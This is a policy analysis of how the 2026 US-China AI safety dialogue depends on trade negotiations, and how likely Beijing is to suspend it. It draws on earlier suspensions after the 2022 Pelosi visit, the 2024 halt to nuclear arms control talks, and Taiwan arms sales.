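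The Lima statement of 2024 covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, but it was much firmer than the Shenzhen agreement. It required human "control", and both governments published it. The Shenzhen agreement is known from a television interview with a finance minister. It has no published text, and Beijing has not confirmed it. Xi did say that AI should always remain under human control, so he and Trump may well have discussed the subject and agreed. That would be a useful basis for talks between the two militaries, but it is too vague for either side to accuse the other of breaking it.

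### Whether the November exchange took place

The dialogue does not appear to have met as a separate session in November, and no report of one seems to have appeared by early December. On 17 November, EconoTimes reported that the governments had not announced a date. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, but the Chinese account of the summit mentions no meeting of AI officials. On 23 November, Brookings held an online event, *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026), on how the two countries were moving forward with the dialogue and the incident channel.

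The governments may regard the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen as the exchange they had promised. Both used the word "exchange", which does not require a formal meeting, so each could claim to have kept its promise. Officials may also have met quietly during the summit, since Bessent was there. Or the exchange may have been delayed, though neither government has said so or blamed the other for a delay.

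Nothing suggests that Beijing suspended the dialogue. It announced no halt and gave no reason for one, and Xi asked for more communication on AI three days after the chip rule. After only a few weeks, it is too soon to tell whether the missed date will lead to a lapse, as one did after August 2024. The promise was also more precise this time because it named a month, so reporters can ask what became of it.

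### AI at the trade table

If the commerce ministry's description still holds, the AI dialogue has the same negotiators and schedule as talks on several trade disputes. The most pressing dispute is over the truce that has held back new tariffs and other trade restrictions. The governments extended it in September for only a few months, and Sedensky (2026), in *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls for more balanced US-China trade ties*, describes it as fragile. Greer has also been urging He to keep China's promises on farm purchases and on rare earths, the metals manufacturers need for magnets, electronics and weapons.

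| Subject | Position in early December 2026 | Next date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade truce | In force | Expires 10 January 2027 | Ng |
| Tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction | Agreed in outline, not final | Trump and Xi's meeting in Miami, mid-December | AsiaOne |
| Farm trade | Working group set up under the Board of Trade | First meeting due "soon" | Ng |
| AI dialogue | One session, on 20 September | November 2026; no separate session reported | Xinhua, EconoTimes |
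| AI incident channel | Agreed, apparently not open | None published | EconoTimes |

This arrangement gives the AI dialogue some protection. Both governments currently want more from the trade talks than from the AI talks. China wants lower tariffs and more predictable treatment for its companies, and the United States wants minerals and sales for its farmers. If Beijing walked out of the whole mechanism to protest about something else, it would risk all of this weeks before the truce expires. It took no such risk when it halted climate talks in 2022.

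The trade talks also provide regular meetings. The AI talks lapsed after August 2024 partly because nobody set a date, but Bessent and He have to meet on trade anyway. According to TTNews (2026), by July the two men had met regularly for a year and a half over tariffs, rare earths and TikTok. They are also far more senior than the officials who led the Geneva talks, and each can take a problem straight to his president.

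Scott Bessent and He Lifeng have kept talking despite disputes between their governments. Before their call on 30 July, each government had introduced measures that angered the other. He Lifeng expressed "serious concern" about the American measures. A source familiar with the talks told Axios that China had "continued to escalate and cause chaos" and that there would be "consequences" (*Bessent sets stage for Xi visit in high-level China talk*, 2026). Less than two months later, the two men held the first AI dialogue.

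That is only somewhat encouraging, because the July quarrel was mostly about trade and investment, which the mechanism was set up to handle and negotiators expect to argue about. Beijing might still suspend the trade talks after a large arms sale to Taiwan, or continue them but drop AI from the agenda.

The same arrangement exposes the AI dialogue to disputes it might otherwise have avoided. If the truce collapses in January and Beijing calls off the next round, as it did in September 2018, the AI officials will lose their meeting too, even if neither side has a complaint about AI. A dialogue led by the foreign ministry and the State Department would have no particular reason to stop because of a trade dispute.

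Either side can also use AI safety as leverage more easily. The negotiators kept chip export controls out of the AI discussion in New York, but He could raise them with the same people later the same day under another agenda item. In a call with Greer in early November, the Chinese side complained about American restrictions on trade with China. A negotiator who wants looser chip rules can apply pressure without breaking off the AI dialogue, by delaying the choice of a contact for the incident channel or claiming that the definition of an incident needs more study. Washington could do the same to get rare earths.

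Bessent is also involved in the argument over chips. AsiaOne reports that he had spoken of differences between the Treasury and Lutnick's Commerce Department over AI chip restrictions, but played them down after Shenzhen. In the same interview he defended the new limits on remote access and called Chinese AI models "dangerous". He can still discuss incident alerts, but Chinese officials can hardly treat him as dealing only with safety.

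A less dramatic risk is that other issues crowd AI out of the trade talks. When a truce is about to expire, ministers and their staff will spend their time on tariffs, and trade delegations do not normally bring the specialists needed to discuss how to test models. AI could then drop off the agenda without anyone having decided to end the dialogue. Both governments could truthfully report constructive trade talks after the next round, and few people would notice that AI had not been discussed. Including AI in the trade talks therefore makes an announced suspension less likely, at least while the truce lasts, but does little to prevent this kind of lapse.

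Much of this depends on which Chinese ministry's description is right. If the dialogue is part of the trade mechanism, Beijing cannot easily suspend it without disrupting talks it values. If it is a separate part of the wider relationship, as the foreign ministry's list implies, it could survive a trade war, but Beijing would also lose little by suspending it alone. In Shenzhen the presidents agreed to draw up an action plan for the wider relationship, which would be an obvious place to give the AI dialogue its own officials and dates.

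## How Beijing suspends a channel and how the channel resumes

Beijing has never announced a suspension of the AI talks, so the evidence for how it might do so comes from its other channels with Washington. In the fullest case, on 5 August 2022, China's foreign ministry stopped eight kinds of talks and cooperation in one notice after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. Climate talks resumed after three months, but the last of the military channels took more than two years to resume.

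### The visit and the warnings

Pelosi visited Taiwan on 2 and 3 August 2022. Shattuck (2026) points out in *The Legacy of the Nancy Pelosi Visit to Taiwan* that Beijing's reaction was fairly muted when Speaker Newt Gingrich went in 1997. Other American lawmakers had visited only months before Pelosi, and she asked in an interview why her trip had caused so much more trouble. Foreign ministry spokesman Wang Wenbin answered that she was the third-ranking figure in American politics, had flown in on a military aircraft and had called the visit official (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Wang Wenbin's Regular Press Conference on August 10, 2022*, 2022). Beijing decides how much rank or official character is too much, and its judgement had clearly changed since 1997.

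The two governments also disagreed about who was responsible for the visit. Secretary of State Antony Blinken said that Congress was an independent branch, and Biden had no authority to stop the Speaker, as the Associated Press noted in *China halts climate and military dialogue with US over Pelosi's Taiwan visit* (2022). A spokeswoman for China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs rejected this argument, and Wang later said that the visit had the US government's "connivance and support". Officials who run a channel can therefore lose it over something they had no power to prevent.

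Beijing gave plenty of warning. Wang said Chinese officials had objected at various levels for four months. On 28 July Xi raised the matter directly with Biden, and the Chinese account of their call included the line "those who play with fire will perish by it", according to Axios' *Xi warns Biden not to "play with fire" on Taiwan* (2022).

The rank of whoever issues a Chinese warning is a good indication of how serious it is. *China's Forbearance Has Limits* (Godwin and Miller, 2013), a study for the US National Defense University, describes a ranking that Beijing has followed for decades. A spokesman's remark carries the least weight of the foreign ministry's public protests. A formal ministry statement ranks above it, and a statement by the whole government ranks higher still. Leaders' remarks rank by office, with those of the party's general secretary, now Xi, at the top. The study covers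 warnings that come before China uses force, but the warnings over Pelosi reached the top of the same ranking. A ministry's threat of countermeasures, like the one over chips in November 2026, is a much weaker signal.

The published version of Xi's warning did not name any talks at risk. Washington could tell that Beijing would react strongly, but it could not weigh the visit against the loss of particular channels.

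### The announcement

The foreign ministry published its list two days after Pelosi left. The notice, *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, consists of a sentence giving the reason and eight numbered lines. Three begin with "canceling":

- a talk between theatre commanders
- the defence policy coordination talks, a regular meeting of senior defence officials
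- meetings under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, where officers discuss how to avoid dangerous encounters at sea and in the air

Five begin with "suspending":

- cooperation on returning illegal immigrants
- legal assistance in criminal cases
- cooperation against transnational crime
- cooperation against drugs
- talks on climate change

The notice sets no date or condition for resuming any of the channels it lists. The armed forces, the police and other ministries were responsible for much of that work, so the decision almost certainly came from above the foreign ministry. Beijing could announce a suspension of the AI talks in the same way, whichever ministry was running them.

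All eight items were suspensions in practice, although Beijing used "canceling" for some and "suspending" for others. The wording probably differs because meetings are canceled, while ongoing cooperation is suspended. *ITOW* (2022), from the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research body, prints the Chinese original, in which the first item calls off arrangements for a telephone call between commanders and the next two refer to meetings. The Diplomat read "canceling" as the harsher word, since "suspending" implies that the cooperation might return.

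China's response also included firing missiles over Taiwan, sending more than 100 warplanes and ten warships to exercises around the island, and announcing largely symbolic sanctions on Pelosi and her family (Knickmeyer, Rising and Miller, 2022, *China cuts off vital U.S. contacts over Pelosi Taiwan visit*).

### Beijing's justification and Washington's reply

Chinese officials spent the following week defending the measures. Wang said that other countries' acceptance of the one-China principle, under which Taiwan is part of China, was the "political foundation" of their relations with Beijing. He argued that Pelosi's visit had damaged that foundation, so exchanges based on it would suffer. He added that China had said so in advance: "We said it and we mean it." The defence ministry's spokesman, Wu Qian, said that "communication needs sincerity" and accused Washington of creating crises in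 the name of managing them (Jiang, 2022, *China's Defense Ministry defends cancellation of military talks*). When Beijing halted nuclear arms control talks in July 2024, it similarly said that arms sales to Taiwan had "seriously compromised the political atmosphere" (DW, 2024, *China halts US nuclear arms talks over Taiwan weapons sales*).

Beijing has a serious argument for suspending talks. If every meeting goes ahead on schedule after what Beijing considers a violation of its sovereignty, Washington faces no consequences and has little reason to take the next protest seriously. Haenle and Sher (2022), in *How Pelosi's Taiwan Visit Has Set a New Status Quo*, suggest that Beijing may have concluded that dialogue alone would not deter the United States from changing its policy on Taiwan. President Nixon made much the same argument about Moscow in a letter to his defence secretary that Shattuck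 quotes, writing that the Soviets could not expect to "reap the benefits of cooperation in one area" while exploiting tension in another.

Beijing may have a less principled reason for cutting military talks in particular. Hal Brands, an American historian of strategy, argued in an opinion article carried by Asharq Al-Awsat that Beijing dislikes crisis mechanisms partly because it thinks the United States will act less boldly when it fears that a crisis could get out of hand. On this view, talks on avoiding collisions encourage the United States to take risks with its ships and aircraft near China. Wang's complaint that the United States holds up to a hundred military drills a year around China fits this view, although he did not draw the conclusion himself.

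American officials replied that such talks are not a favour to either side. Blinken and John Kerry, the US climate envoy, said that stopping climate talks would punish the world, not the United States. The White House called the halt to dialogue "irresponsible". When the maritime safety talks resumed in 2024, a senior American military officer said that "both of us owe it to our service members" to operate safely, according to CNN (2024).

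The American reply is most convincing on the maritime talks. A collision could kill both Chinese and American crews, and Beijing stopped the talks just as it was sending large numbers of warships and aircraft into the area. The reply is weaker on drugs and migration, where Washington was mostly asking for Chinese help with American problems. The AI agenda includes both kinds of subject. An incident alert would help whichever country was in danger, while an exchange of testing methods could help one side much more than the other.

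Llewellyn Thompson, a US ambassador to Moscow, objected more broadly to Nixon's linkage. He told a reporter that each negotiation was "another throw of the roulette ball", with no necessary connection to the others. Beijing could accept that view for a technical exchange and still reject it for Taiwan, which it regards as the basis of the relationship.

### What Beijing wanted before it would resume

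Beijing's public demands were too general for anyone to check whether Washington had met them. Wang told the United States to return to the one-China principle and the three joint communiqués, and Wu told it to respect China's core interests. Washington said it had never departed from its one-China policy, and no one could undo Pelosi's visit. This left Beijing free to resume talks whenever it liked and say that conditions had improved.

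Before it would cooperate on drugs, Beijing wanted the Chinese police's Institute of Forensic Science taken off the Entity List, the US Commerce Department's trade blacklist. The department had added the institute in May 2020 and removed it on 16 November 2023, the day after Biden and Xi met at Woodside. *US Lifts Sanctions on Chinese Institute to Seek Fentanyl Cooperation* (Ching, 2023) quotes an American statement that called the listing "a barrier" to cooperation. A senior Commerce Department official later testified that China had not been willing to cooperate until the institute was off the list, according to the South China Morning Post's *China 'not willing' to cooperate on fentanyl crisis*.

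The blacklisting was unrelated to Pelosi's visit and predated it by more than two years. Beijing had suspended the cooperation over Taiwan, then settled a separate grievance before resuming it. Chinese commentators considered this fair. A researcher quoted by Global Times (2023) said the United States was correcting "its past errors", and the foreign ministry had complained that Washington was punishing the agencies whose help it wanted.

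Four Republican senators, including future vice president J.D. Vance, objected that the concession would embolden China, according to *Hagerty, Blackburn, Britt, Vance Urge Biden Admin to Return China Lab* (2023), from Senator Bill Hagerty's office. Their worry is reasonable, because a government that wins a concession for ending a suspension has a reason to start another. But Washington got something in return. White House officials said in *Background Press Call on the Counternarcotics Working Group Trip to Beijing* (2024) that China had warned its chemical companies about trading in the ingredients of fentanyl, shut some companies down and reported 145 incidents to an international drug database, its first reports in nearly three years.

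If Beijing suspended the AI talks, even over Taiwan, it could likewise ask for relief from chip controls as the price of resuming them.

### How the channels resumed

Kerry and his Chinese counterpart, Xie Zhenhua, never entirely stopped talking. At the UN climate conference in November 2022, Kerry said they were speaking informally, without agendas, notes or decisions, according to Climate Home News' *Biden and Xi unshackle Cop27 climate teams to formalise talks*. A month earlier, he had said that only Biden and Xi could restart the formal talks, according to E&E News' *Biden's thaw with China could shape the climate talks*. The presidents met in Bali on 14 November, and Biden said afterwards that Xi had agreed to resume them, according to the Associated Press' *China, US to resume climate talks halted after Pelosi trip* (2022). Two days later, asked whether formal talks had resumed, Kerry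 told reporters, "Yes, we are talking", according to CNN (2022). Beijing had announced the suspension publicly, but an analyst told Climate Home that it had not officially announced the end.

The military talks and drug cooperation did not resume for another year, until the summit at Woodside. In its summary, which Shattuck quotes, the White House welcomed their return and in the same passage announced government talks on AI. The AI talks therefore began as part of the effort to repair the damage from August 2022.

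Even after the presidents agreed at Woodside to resume military talks, officials took months to meet. The top American officer, General Charles Q. Brown, spoke to his Chinese counterpart in December 2023. Defence policy officials met at the Pentagon the following month, according to the Department of Defense (2024), and U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2024) hosted the maritime talks in Honolulu in April. The theatre commanders did not speak by video until ten months after Woodside. The Taipei Times (2024) reported that this was the first call ever held at that level, which means the theatre commanders' talks that Beijing cancelled in 2022 had not yet begun.

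Cooperation on returning migrants resumed in 2024 with a small charter flight, followed at the end of June by a larger one carrying 116 people (Los Angeles Times, *U.S. expels 116 Chinese migrants in first 'large' flight in 5 years*, 2024). Neither government seems to have announced when legal assistance and cooperation against transnational crime resumed. In August 2024 both said they were continuing to work together on law enforcement (Lim, *US, China agree to expand military talks, continue AI cooperation*, 2024).

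The table counts from 5 August 2022 to the first formal meeting or practical step, rounded to the nearest month.

| Channel | Word in the notice | Resumed | Gap in months | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate talks | Suspending | 14–16 November 2022 | 3 | Associated Press, CNN |
| Defence policy coordination talks | Canceling | 8–9 January 2024 | 17 | Department of Defense |
| Counternarcotics | Suspending | 30 January 2024, first meeting of a new working group | 18 | White House |
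| Maritime safety talks | Canceling | 3–4 April 2024 | 20 | U.S. Indo-Pacific Command |
| Return of illegal immigrants | Suspending | Early 2024; first large flight at the end of June | 23 to the large flight | Los Angeles Times |
| Theatre commanders' talk | Canceling | 10 September 2024 (9 September in the US) | 25 | Taipei Times |
| Legal assistance in criminal cases | Suspending | No announced date | Unknown | Lim |
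| Cooperation against transnational crime | Suspending | No announced date | Unknown | Lim |

Chinese officials credit the presidents with the decisions to resume talks. According to Jiang (2024), in *Chinese, US theater commanders hold video call*, the defence ministry said the commanders' call followed the "consensus" that Xi and Biden had reached the year before. Leaving the decision to the presidents is practical because a ministry that has stopped talks in the name of sovereignty would find it hard to restart them on its own without seeming to back down, whereas Xi can present their return as a contribution to better relations. Leaders also need results to announce at a summit, and restoring old talks is easier than negotiating something new.

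The length of a suspension therefore depends a good deal on when the presidents next meet. In 2022, Biden and Xi were already due to meet in Bali three months after Pelosi's visit, but they didn't meet again until a year later. Trump and Xi met much more often in 2026. If they keep doing so, a suspension could end sooner than most of the 2022 suspensions did, unless Beijing calls off the summits too.

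### Why Beijing chose these channels

The usual explanation is that Beijing cuts the channels that Washington values more than Beijing does. The Diplomat noted that the list covered several of Biden's priorities but left out economic and trade talks, arguably China's top priority. Knickmeyer and colleagues wrote that Beijing left them out because it wanted Biden to lift the tariffs that Trump had imposed. Joanna Lewis of Georgetown University told E&E News that China was looking for a signal "that would actually sting". Shattuck also thinks Beijing understood that the cuts would hurt the United States more than China.

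Trade fits this explanation very well, and so do drugs, since fentanyl was killing tens of thousands of Americans a year. Climate fits fairly well. A working group on subjects such as methane and clean power was due to hold its first official meeting that September, but it was cancelled, according to Climate Home News' *US-China climate working group cancelled after Pelosi's Taiwan visit*. However, China could pursue its own targets and attend UN negotiations without talking to Kerry, and Wang said it would do both.

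The military talks are harder to explain this way. The Diplomat argued that losing them was just as harmful to Beijing. If Brands is right, Beijing disagreed and saw some advantage in leaving the Americans uncertain. Beijing had also long had a habit of cutting military contacts. It did so in 2010 after an arms sale to Taiwan, and the US defence secretary, Robert Gates, complained that military relations were the only area where progress was being "held hostage". By 2022 Beijing had also suspended cooperation on climate, drugs and migration, which is a bad sign for any newer form of cooperation.

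A bigger difficulty is that Beijing had not officially suspended contact between the presidents or between diplomats, as Haenle and Sher pointed out two weeks after the visit. Washington surely valued these contacts at least as much as a working group on methane. Beijing needed them too, if only to keep the crisis from becoming a war.

Many of the channels Beijing did cut were also hardly working. The defence policy talks had last met in September 2021 and the maritime group that December. The commanders had never spoken. The 2024 deportation flight was the first large one in five years, so there had been no large flights for some time before Pelosi's visit. The official on the White House press call said drug cooperation had been stalled for "quite a number of years", and China's gap in reporting to the drug database also began before August 2022. The pandemic explains some of these gaps,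 and regular meetings are normally months apart. Still, Beijing announced eight measures while giving up far less than eight working channels. The main exception was climate, where the envoys had met repeatedly.

The climate talks were also the first to resume. Beijing could have suspended them for much longer if it had mainly wanted to withhold what Biden's officials valued most. By November, China, the world's largest emitter, was attending a UN climate conference, and refusing to talk to the second-largest emitter did not help its reputation. The Communist Party congress, at which Xi won a third term, was also over, and Haenle and Sher had thought Xi would be especially reluctant to back down before it.

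### A simplified comparison

One way to combine these explanations is to imagine Beijing making the same comparison for each channel. It suspends the channel if:

**value of the protest + pressure on Washington > loss of the channel + cost of Washington's answer**

This comparison is a simplification. Nobody can measure the four terms, and Xi, the army and the foreign ministry may each weigh them differently. Once Beijing has acted, it is also easy to make the comparison fit what it did. The comparison is mainly useful for showing which facts would make a suspension more or less likely.

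Zhang's *Cautious Bully* (2019) studied China's disputes in the South China Sea from 1990 to 2015 and treated cancelled meetings as a form of diplomatic sanction. It found that China used coercion infrequently, and was more likely to use it when it needed to show resolve and did not depend heavily on the other country for markets or supplies. China preferred non-military methods when it feared that the other country would build up defences or alliances against it. The targets were much weaker than the United States, but a similar pattern appeared in 2022, when Beijing showed its resolve over Taiwan but did not suspend the trade talks.

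Zhang also argues that China punishes one country partly to deter others. That would explain why Beijing imposed a suspension that was unlikely to change American policy. Haenle and Sher put more weight on Chinese domestic politics, citing early reports that some Chinese people were disappointed when Pelosi's plane landed safely. Other countries and the Chinese public could both see the notice of 5 August, so it is hard to tell which audience mattered more.

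The measures achieved little as pressure on Washington. Senator Ed Markey led another congressional delegation to Taiwan within weeks, and the White House said that nothing had changed in its one-China policy. The US response also did little harm to Beijing. Washington summoned the Chinese ambassador over the military exercises, criticised the suspensions and kept asking to talk. Other governments have sometimes made such linkage more damaging to China. Shattuck writes that when Beijing punished Lithuania for closer ties with Taiwan, Lithuania found other markets and the European Union became more wary of depending on China.

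Governments also drop linkage when it gets in the way of something they want more. Shattuck gives two examples. President Bill Clinton tied China's trade status to human rights in 1993 and gave up the condition a year later, although China had not met it. In the late 1980s Mikhail Gorbachev stopped insisting on a comprehensive arms control package, which allowed a separate treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Beijing may have made a similar calculation about climate talks by November 2022.

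By the same reasoning, Beijing would lose little by cutting the AI incident channel in December 2026, because the channel apparently has not opened. Beijing cancelled the commanders' call in 2022 at a similar stage, while officials were still arranging it. Cutting the incident channel would also attract attention, since the presidents agreed to it at a summit. However, Washington's response could hurt Beijing more this time. The trade truce is close to expiring, and Shattuck thinks Trump might respond with tariffs if he felt that Beijing was testing him. In August 2026, before the presidents had agreed to the incident channel, Shattuck saw an "immense risk" that Beijing would suspend the AI talks if American politicians acted in support of Taiwan. He warned that Beijing could also halt progress on a trade deal, but Beijing protected trade in 2022.

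## Taiwan arms sales and the halt to nuclear arms control talks

The closest precedent for a suspension of the AI talks is China's halt to nuclear arms control talks. The US and China opened official talks on nuclear weapons in the same month that Biden and Xi agreed to talk about AI, and like the AI talks in Geneva, they were held only once. On 17 July 2024, Beijing announced that it was holding off on a second round because of US arms sales to Taiwan.

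### One meeting, two agendas

Sun Xiaobo, head of the arms control department at China's foreign ministry, met Mallory Stewart, the US assistant secretary of state for arms control, in Washington on 6 November 2023. The two governments had last held such a meeting in 2018, according to *China, U.S. Hold Rare Arms Control Talks* (Kuramitsu, 2023). In *China–US talks offer optimism at bleak time for arms control* (2023), Patricia Lewis of the London think tank Chatham House was hopeful after years of what she called fruitless "talks about talks".

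Both governments described the meeting as candid, in-depth and constructive, but they wanted to discuss different things. The Americans wanted China to be more open about its nuclear forces and to agree on practical steps to reduce risk. The Chinese foreign ministry's list of topics included the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the biological and chemical weapons conventions and security in outer space, but not China's arsenal. A senior American official told Reuters the next day, "I wouldn't say we learned anything new from them."

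According to *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals* (Liang and Kuramitsu, 2024), the United States proposed that the two countries notify each other of missile launches, set up a crisis hotline and agree on ways to avoid dangerous encounters in space. The hotline closely resembles the AI incident channel that Bessent proposed almost three years later.

Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside to continue the arms control consultations, without setting a date. On 15 May 2024 Bonnie Jenkins, the under secretary of state for arms control, told a Senate committee that China had declined a second meeting and had given no substantive answer to the proposals. The Geneva talks on AI had taken place the day before. Chinese diplomats were therefore willing to discuss AI with Washington while already refusing to discuss nuclear weapons.

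### The arms sales and the announcement

Between the November meeting and the July announcement, the US government approved four sales to Taiwan worth just over $1 billion in total. *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (Liang 2024) lists them along with a larger sum in military financing.

| Date | What Washington approved | Value |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Military electronics and support | $300 million |
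| February 2024 | Military electronics and support | $75 million |
| April 2024 | Military financing, for loans and loan guarantees | $2 billion |
| 5 June 2024 | Spare and repair parts for F-16 fighters | $300 million |
| 18 June 2024 | Drones and loitering munitions, which circle before they strike | $360 million |

The sales were modest, and as Liang points out, an approval does not always lead to a contract. The financing may have offended Beijing more, because Washington normally offers it to sovereign states and had first offered it to Taiwan only in August 2023. Beijing was also angry about the May inauguration of Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te, whom it regards as a separatist.

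On 12 July China's foreign ministry announced countermeasures against six American military companies and five executives. Its spokesman, Lin Jian, defended the measures by calling Taiwan "the first red line that cannot be crossed" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 15, 2024*, 2024).

Two days later, China News Service, a state agency, asked Lin about American complaints that China was refusing another round of arms control talks. He blamed the arms sales and other American actions, and said China had decided to "hold off discussion with the US on a new round", according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2024* (2024). Xinhua's *China* (2024) uses "suspend" instead of "hold off".

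No second round was scheduled, so Beijing had stopped only the discussions about arranging one. It had already been refusing to set a date for at least two months. Lin's answer turned that refusal into a suspension, with a public reason and a demand, as vague as those of 2022, that Washington "respect China's core interests".

When reporters at the same press conference asked about possible new restrictions on chip sales, Lin condemned American "attempts to block and suppress" China's chip industry but announced no response. He answered new American visa restrictions over human rights with matching restrictions on American officials. He announced a halt to talks only over Taiwan. One press conference is weak evidence, but it fits the priority Beijing gives Taiwan among its core interests.

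The State Department called the decision "unfortunate" and said China was following Russia, which had refused to separate arms control from its quarrel with Washington over Ukraine. DW reported that the Biden administration's policy was "compartmentalization", or keeping nuclear weapons separate from other disputes. State Department spokesman Matthew Miller said Beijing's approach increased the risk of an arms race and that Washington was still open to practical steps to reduce risk. Chinese analysts in Global Times' *US 'shifts blame' after damaging political atmosphere for arms control talks* (2024) responded that Washington was shifting the blame while still trying to contain China.

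### Whether Taiwan was the reason

Gregory Kulacki of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, doubted within a week that the arms sales were the whole explanation. In *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US. Here's Why* (2024), he notes that Lin also referred to other American acts without naming them. He takes these to include tariffs, restrictions on technology and growing American military activity near China.

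He also thinks that both sides left the November meeting disappointed. The Americans had hoped to learn more about China's forces, while the Chinese saw no sign that Washington would stop treating China as a strategic competitor. Unofficial talks in Shanghai four months later went no better. Hu Side, a former director of China's nuclear weapons laboratory, led the Chinese group, and one of its long-standing members told Kulacki's organisation that he had "lost heart". Senior officials received a summary of the Chinese experts' opinions, which Kulacki thinks very likely influenced the decision to suspend the official talks.

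Lin's words support this argument less well than Kulacki suggests. Lin complained of damage to China's "core interests", and since Taiwan comes first among these, the acts he did not name may have concerned Taiwan too. Kulacki also cannot show how senior officials interpreted the summaries. But if he is right about technology restrictions, Beijing halted the arms control talks partly because of the chip dispute, even though Taiwan was the only reason it named.

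China also has other reasons to avoid these talks. It has long argued that its arsenal is far too small for it to join arms control negotiations with the United States and Russia, as APLN's *China-US Nuclear Arms Control Talks* explains. In 2024 the Pentagon put China's stockpile at about 500 operational warheads, expected to double by 2030, against roughly 3,800 for the United States. Openness is riskier for the weaker side, because an attacker that knows how many weapons it has and where they are can destroy them more easily. A limit agreed while China is still expanding its arsenal would also preserve the American lead.

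Beijing preferred to discuss a treaty in which each country would promise never to use nuclear weapons first. A White House official said Washington would not "shy away" from that subject, according to the Arms Control Association's *Biden Arms Policy Stays Course Despite Buildup*, though Jenkins had questioned how China's policy fitted with its growing arsenal. China still did not agree to a second meeting, which suggests that it objected to more than the agenda.

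The June arms sales cannot have caused China's refusal to meet, because China had already refused by mid-May. The earlier sales and the April financing might have. But American officials had been complaining publicly about the refusal for two months when Lin cited Taiwan as the reason. Beijing probably found it less embarrassing to be seen protesting over its sovereignty than avoiding questions about its warheads.

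Within six weeks of halting the arms control talks, Beijing agreed to arrange a second round of AI talks and a call between military commanders, so anger alone is unlikely to explain the halt. Most likely, the arms sales gave Beijing a reason to protest, and it chose to halt the arms control talks because it had little wish to continue them anyway.

Records of what Chinese diplomats said in private could help show whether Taiwan arms sales were the real reason for the halt. Taiwan was probably the real obstacle if the diplomats offered a date early in 2024 and withdrew it after a sale, but more likely a convenient explanation if they never offered one. A long pause in arms sales would also test this, since the talks should resume if only the sales had blocked them.

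An American official was similarly sceptical that November, when China's defence minister, Dong Jun, declined to meet his American counterpart, Lloyd Austin, in Laos. Beijing cited arms sales, but the official doubted that this was the real reason, because Beijing had given several others for refusing talks in recent years (Robertson, 2024, *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks*). Beijing did have a recent sale to object to, as Washington had announced nearly $2 billion in radars and air defence systems for Taiwan only a few weeks earlier. But the sale did not prevent an agreement on AI, because Xi met Biden in Lima days before Dong's refusal became public and agreed to the statement on human control of nuclear weapons.

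### How often an arms sale costs a dialogue

Most arms sales to Taiwan do not lead Beijing to suspend anything. The Pentagon's Defense Security Cooperation Agency, which publishes the notices that go to Congress, announced sales to Taiwan on roughly 35 dates between October 2008 and December 2025. Beijing openly cut off a dialogue and blamed an arms sale three times in that period, in October 2008, January 2010 and July 2024.

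On 3 October 2008, the George W. Bush administration notified Congress of arms sales to Taiwan worth about $6.5 billion. Within days, Beijing called off senior visits and other military exchanges, and indefinitely postponed meetings on stopping the spread of weapons of mass destruction. US and Chinese defence officials resumed talks in February 2009, after Barack Obama became president.

The Obama administration notified Congress of its first arms package for Taiwan, worth about $6.4 billion, on 29 January 2010. The next day Beijing suspended military exchanges and postponed a round of strategic security and arms control consultations. President Hu Jintao still came to Washington in April for Obama's nuclear security summit, so leaders kept meeting while working-level arms control talks were on hold. Beijing similarly preserved contact between presidents in 2022. The two defence ministers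 met in Hanoi in October 2010, and the annual Defense Consultative Talks resumed that December.

These cases make it harder to dismiss Taiwan as an excuse for the 2024 halt. Beijing had already halted talks on weapons twice in response to arms sales, both times within days of a very large package. But the 2024 sales were much smaller, and Beijing waited four weeks after the last of them.

The value of a sale seems to matter a lot. The table shows the five dates since 2008 when Washington announced more than $5 billion in arms sales to Taiwan.

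| Date of sale | Approximate value | What happened to talks |
|---|---|---|
| October 2008 | $6.5 billion | Beijing halted military exchanges and meetings on weapons of mass destruction |
| January 2010 | $6.4 billion | Beijing suspended military exchanges and postponed arms control consultations |
| September 2011 | $5.9 billion | Beijing postponed some military exchanges, but the main defence talks met in December |
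| August 2019 | $8 billion | Beijing threatened to sanction companies but announced no halt to talks |
| December 2025 | $11 billion | Beijing reportedly broke off planning for a Pentagon official's visit |

Some military contact was disrupted after four of the five larger sales, though Beijing clearly announced a suspension after only two. Beijing mostly responded to smaller sales with protests and, in recent years, sanctions on the companies involved. These sanctions may partly replace suspensions, because they let Beijing respond to a sale without losing a channel it also uses.

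The one-in-twelve figure is a poor forecast of what would happen after the next sale. It rests on only three cases, and the one in 2024 followed a series of sales, so no single sale clearly caused it. About six of the 35 dates fell between August 2022 and November 2023, when Beijing had already cut most of its military talks and had little left to suspend. The count also leaves out quiet refusals, such as China's failure to schedule an arms control meeting in the spring of 2024.

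American presidents also choose when to sell arms to Taiwan. The German Marshall Fund's *A Holdup of US Arms for Taiwan*, by Bonnie Glaser and Noah Munk, identifies earlier interruptions to sales in 2005–2006, 2007–2008 and 2011–2015, which often occurred because officials in Washington feared damage to cooperation with China. If presidents hold back the sales most likely to disrupt important talks, Beijing's response to the sales that go ahead will make it look more tolerant than it is.

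There is hardly any evidence of how arms sales affect the AI talks. After the modest sales of June 2024, Beijing still promised another round that August. The talks then lapsed, so Beijing had no meetings to cancel when Washington announced the record package of December 2025. Washington has not announced a large arms sale since the new dialogue opened in September 2026.

### A record package and a larger one on hold

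Beijing answered the December 2025 package by sanctioning 20 American defence companies and ten executives, and held large military exercises around Taiwan at the end of the month. It also dropped discussions about a visit to Beijing by Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, according to Harici's *China delays Pentagon policy chief's visit*, which summarises a Financial Times report. Beijing does not seem to have announced a halt to any existing dialogue.

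Congress informally cleared an arms package for Taiwan worth about $14 billion in January 2026, but by 9 November the White House had still not sent the formal notification, according to the German Marshall Fund. After the Beijing summit in May, Trump said he was undecided about the package (Blanchard and Lee, 2026, *Taiwan says it has not been told by US of arms sales*). He also called arms sales "a very good negotiating chip".

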